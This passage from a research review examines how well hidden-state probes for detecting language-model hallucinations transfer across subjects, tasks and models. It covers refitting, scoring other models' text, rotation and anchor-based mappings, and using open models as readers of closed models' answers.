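| | With added word | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | With added word | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The added word improved five of the six results on new question sets but lowered the TriviaQA score for two of the models. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the improvement to the balanced labels, which they argue prevent a probe from using shortcuts such as answer length.

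The balancing doesn't fully achieve that, because length can still predict agreement when combined with the added word, though not alone. If long answers are usually wrong, a probe can learn that "False" after a long answer is usually right. The team's main probe, a small neural network, can learn such combinations. The gain may therefore come from the added word itself. Like PRISM's question, the word could make the hidden states better reflect whether the answer is true. The comparison can't separate the two explanations because the ordinary probes read a different token.

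The linear probes in the same study provide better evidence of a shared signal. A linear probe can't combine length with the added word unless the model's hidden states already combine them. The linear method that did best on TriviaQA still scored between 0.56 and 0.70 on the new question sets. These scores are above chance but too low for most practical uses.

### Why detectors fail to transfer

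One explanation is that models have no common truth signal. The neuron study and the results of Orgad and colleagues fit this, but a failed probe shows only that this probe, trained on its particular data, didn't find a common signal. Bhandari and colleagues; Zhang, Yu and colleagues; and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler all found some transfer among factual statements or questions, so it is unlikely that every subject has an entirely separate signal. It is much less clear whether factual recall shares a signal with maths or summarisation.

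A second explanation is that a common signal exists but information about the subject masks it. PRISM provides the most direct evidence, since the same statements gave much more similar truth directions when the prompt included a question about whether they were true. The benefit of varied training data also fits this explanation, because a probe trained on several subjects is less likely to rely on features specific to one.

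If the signal is masked, a method that keeps only the directions in which answers vary most may discard part of the signal. Bhandari and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers. With 64 directions, the probe kept 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. With 16, it kept 72% on TriviaQA and had no significant advantage on PopQA. PALE keeps five directions but computes its score differently, so these results may not apply directly. It should still be tested with more directions on less similar questions.

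The third explanation is that "hallucination" covers several kinds of error. In RAGTruth, it means a claim that the source text doesn't support, while in TriviaQA it means a false claim. A detector has to compare a claim with the source to tell whether it is supported, so even a perfect signal of truth wouldn't be enough for RAGTruth.

Errors also differ within a single dataset. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to predict the pattern across those answers from the hidden states of one. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for recognising those on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A detector that mostly picks up guessing will therefore do well where the model often guesses but badly where it often repeats the same error. Dubanowska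 and colleagues recommend building detectors for narrower problems, such as whether a model knows anything about a named person or place.

The second and third explanations seem the most plausible, and both may be right. Masking could explain failures when only the subject changes, while different kinds of error could explain failures between tasks such as trivia and summarisation. Most of these studies change the subject, task and answer format together, so the effect of each can't be separated. A better test would use free-form factual questions in law, science and finance, then switch to summaries in the same three subjects. If a detector transferred between subjects but not from questions to summaries, the type of error would be the main obstacle. If it failed between subjects even on the same task, masking or separate signals would be more likely, and repeating the test with a PRISM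 question could help distinguish between them.

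## Whether detectors work on other language models

A company may replace the language model behind its chatbot several times a year, so it matters whether a detector still works after the change. That can mean three things:

- **Refitting:** the method works on a new model once someone trains it again on that model's hidden states.
- **Reading another model's text:** a detector built on one model can judge answers that a different model wrote.
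- **Moving the probe:** the weights of a probe trained on one model's hidden states also work on another model's hidden states.

Suppose a team has a probe for Llama and switches its chatbot to Qwen. The team can train a new probe on Qwen, run Qwen's answers through Llama and use the old probe there, or apply the old probe's weights directly to Qwen's hidden states. The first two options often work. The third fails unless the team has a way to translate between the two models' hidden states.

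### Refitting a detector

PALE's results on Llama, OPT and Qwen models are evidence only about how the method performs when it is refitted to each model. PALE computed new averages and covariance matrices for each reader model, and that same model wrote the test answers.

A detector that works after refitting may still fail under the other two options. *ActMap* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a compressed map of a model's hidden states. When trained and tested on the same kind of data, it matched a method that reads the full hidden states and beat all the other baselines in twelve comparisons. But its decision boundaries did not carry over between tasks, models or model sizes.

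Refitting a detector for a new model takes little compute if the labelled texts still exist. PALE's training answers are plain text, and their labels don't depend on which model processes them. For TruthfulQA, the new model would need to process only about 1,200 short texts.

### Labelling made-up names and dates with web search

The best-known test on other models' text comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their detectors look for false entities, such as invented people, dates and citations, in answers several paragraphs long. They made the training data in four steps:

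1. They collected thousands of requests for detailed answers about general topics, famous people, scientific references and court cases.
2. The model under study answered them normally, so the errors are natural hallucinations.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels count as hallucinated.
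4. A program gave every token in an entity that entity's label.

The labels are useful but noisy. A person who checked the labels for 50 entities agreed with 84% of them. When the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The simplest detector is a linear probe near the end of the model. It gives token i the score

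p(i) = σ(w · h(i) + b),

where h(i) is the token's hidden state and w and b are learned. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so training gradually shifts from scoring every token to scoring the highest one in each entity. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that slightly change the model itself.

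The table shows the AUROC of detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, including a form of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. HealthBench, a set of medical requests, was not in the training data.

| Detector | Long factual answers | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Obeso and colleagues then trained a LoRA detector on each of five models, using only that model's own answers, and tested it on the other four models' answers. AUROC on those answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on the model's own answers. A detector on Mistral Small 24B also did about as well after training on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as on Mistral's own, with AUROC differing by at most 0.02.

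These detectors are still too unreliable for many uses. On long answers, the best ones caught about 70% of the false entities while flagging 10% of the supported ones.

### Whose uncertainty a probe reads

When Llama processes an answer written by Mistral, Llama's hidden states can't show Mistral's uncertainty. A detector that relied mainly on the writing model's uncertainty should therefore do much worse on other models' text. Performance drops only slightly, which suggests that these detectors mostly rely on what another capable model could infer from reading the text. The same is true of the second-model probe for repeated errors.

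The detectors may still be picking up uncertainty, but in the model reading the text rather than the one that wrote it. Models trained on similar text are probably unsure about many of the same obscure facts. Also, an entity is labeled as hallucinated if the web search finds too little evidence, so a detector that flagged any obscure name could do fairly well on every model's answers.

The facts a detector has learned also seem to affect its accuracy. Larger models made better detectors, and every detector did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned. However, larger detectors may do better partly because their adapters are larger.

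Checking an answer against a supplied source depends less on what the detecting model knows. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had open models read the source, question and answer together, then trained a logistic regression on the average hidden state of the answer's tokens. On RAGTruth's test set, which has answers from six models, AUROC was 0.879 when a 3-billion-parameter model read the text and 0.894 when a 14-billion-parameter model did. AUROC fell by about 0.02 when one model's answers were left out of the training data.

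RAGTruth's mixture of tasks can inflate overall scores, but these probes also worked within each task, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88. Asking the same reader models directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73.

That comparison doesn't show how much hidden states add to the other signals a detector can observe. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined the output-side signals available when a model answers into one strong baseline. Adding hidden states to it raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions, so a probe that scores well alone can still mostly duplicate signals that are easier to obtain.

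### A detector trained on one model's mathematics

Transfer can also fail when a detector scores another model's text. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TokenHD, which fine-tunes small Qwen3 models to score every token of an answer. The training answers were GPT-4o mini's solutions to maths problems. Four other models marked the faulty passages, and the researchers weighted each model's labels by how well they agreed with those of stronger models on a small validation set.

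The main measure is F1 over the tokens of faulty answers, which two stronger models labelled. The detector generalised well to maths answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B, but not to maths answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash or to code. The table gives F1 for the 8-billion-parameter detector on Math-500 (competition maths problems) and CodeElo (programming problems).

| Training | GPT-4o mini, maths | GPT-4o mini, code | Gemini 2.0 Flash, maths | Gemini 2.0 Flash, code |
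|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini's maths only | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Maths and code from both models | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Separate detectors, weights averaged | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Training on the mixed data greatly improved detection in code. Part of the gain may come from flagging more tokens overall, since the detector flagged 5% of the tokens in GPT-4o mini's correct programs, up from 1%. Averaging the weights of separately trained detectors avoids retraining on all the data, but it made performance in maths worse. The averaged detector flagged 39% of the tokens in Gemini's correct maths answers, compared with 4% before.

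Min and colleagues attribute the low score on Gemini's maths to how its answers differ from the training data. But adding Gemini's maths answers to the training data raised F1 only from 0.41 to 0.42, so unfamiliar style is probably not the main problem. Gemini's errors may be subtler or take up fewer tokens, which would lower F1 even for an equally good detector. In *HalluPeer*, by contrast, changing the model that planted the errors made little difference.

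### Why a probe's weights don't fit another model

A probe assigns one weight to each number in a hidden state. Qwen2.5 3B has 2,048 numbers per hidden state and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a probe for one can't be applied to the other. Even when two models have hidden states of the same size, a probe for one shouldn't be expected to work on the other, because nothing in separate training makes them store the same information along the same axes.

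Suppose two models have hidden states of only two numbers. In model A, true answers average (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0), so the mass-mean direction is θ = (4, 0). Model B separates true and false answers equally well, but along its second axis, with averages of (0, 2) and (0, −2). The probe from A gives both of B's averages a score of 0. Rotating θ by 90 degrees gives (0, 4), which separates B's answers as well as θ separates A's.

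Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, tested four kinds of hidden-state detector, including SAPLMA, on model families absent from the training data. They padded the hidden states to a common size, but the average AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.52. These detectors scored 0.64 to 0.68 when the model stayed the same and only the question set was new.

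### Translating between models

A rotation like the one in the example can be learned without labels. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 ordinary sentences through two models and recorded the hidden states about 60% of the way through each. If the rows of A and B are the two models' centred vectors for the same sentences, the best rotation comes from a singular value decomposition:

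BᵀA = U Σ Vᵀ, R = U Vᵀ.

The probe for the second model is then Rθ. If the two models have hidden states of different sizes, R also converts between them.

Across twelve pairs of models, mass-mean probes moved from one model to another had an average AUROC of 0.82 on TruthfulQA statements, compared with 0.87 for mass-mean probes trained on the new model. The best probe trained on the new model scored 0.93, which is 0.11 higher than the moved probes. More flexible mappings between models matched the sentences' hidden states more closely but moved probes less well, because they shrank directions in which the hidden states of ordinary text vary little, and part of the truth direction lies along those directions.

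Moving a probe from a single other model saves only a modest number of labels, since a probe trained on 21 labelled TruthfulQA examples from the new model did as well. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining when the original labelled texts are available, and moving the probe when those texts are private or deleted.

Their TruthfulQA test used prepared statements, whose truth is the same for every model, but chatbots differ in which questions they answer wrongly. In the test closest to detecting a chatbot's own errors, probes predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on the new model scored 0.78, while one transferred from another model scored 0.71. The gap arose partly because the models behaved differently on the same prompts.

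Bakker and Louizos avoid learning a mapping. They choose a few hundred reference texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by its angle to every anchor:

s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

Here u and v combine the hidden states from all layers. Rotating both vectors doesn't change the angle between them, and 300 anchors give 300 numbers whatever the model's size. A probe trained on one model's angles predicted whether another model's maths solutions would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the second model itself. But on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, maths probes trained on other models scored 0.52, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.79. A mapping made without labels can therefore fail even when the new model's hidden states contain the signal, and a user needs some labelled answers to detect the failure.

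CHORD learns from relations among layers, tokens and parts of the hidden state. During training, it repeatedly holds out one model and favours changes to the detector that also improve detection on that model. Its average AUROC on new model families was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the best method that needs no training. The same seven question sets appeared in training and testing, so the result doesn't show how well CHORD works when both the model and the subject are new. Refusals also counted as truthful, so some of a detector's score could come from recognising them.

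Detectors transfer more easily between related models. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) rotated probe weights from Vicuna 7B to fit Mistral 7B, which improved transfer, but the probe still did worse than probes transferred within a model family. *HalluWord* (2026) proposes a mapping between models that answer questions about images. The method runs the new model's answers through the old model to collect matching pairs of hidden states. The old model is not needed after that, which is the main advantage over continuing to run every new answer through it.

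### Closed models

Outsiders can't read the hidden states of leading closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so only their developers can refit a probe for them or transfer an existing one. Bakker and Louizos note that probes already help catch misuse in deployed models.

People without access to a closed model's activations can have an open model read its answers and use the open model's activations instead. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested this on RAGTruth with seven open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The best two had an AUROC of 0.85 on GPT-4's answers and 0.81 to 0.84 on answers from the other five models in the dataset. The smallest open model's overall AUROC was only about 0.01 lower than theirs. However, the training data included answers from all six models that wrote the test answers, and one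 of the detector's inputs was the score of an existing hallucination detector.

The closed models tested in these studies were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released by early 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026. An open model checking a stronger model's answers will more often lack the knowledge to verify factual claims, and if errors are rarer, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms. In Rathmayr and colleagues' test, F1 was only about 0.40 on answers from the two models with error rates near 10%, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 overall.

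Checking answers against a supplied source is the most promising use of an open reader, because small readers did nearly as well as large ones. For questions without a source, users can search the web, resample the answer or ask a second model. PALE could also work with an open reader, but its published tests don't cover that case. Before relying on any of these methods, a user should label a sample of the closed model's answers to measure the detector's accuracy and set its threshold.
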